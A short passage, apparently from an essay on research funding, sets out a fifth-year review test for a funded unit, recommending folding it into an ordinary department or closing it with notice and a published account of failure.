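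The fifth-year test is stricter. If researchers in only one field have changed what they do, the funder can still support good work in that field, but should probably do so through an ordinary department, which would cost less. If nobody has changed anything, the funder should give its two years' notice and publish an account of what went wrong, because funders have very few descriptions of failed units to learn from.
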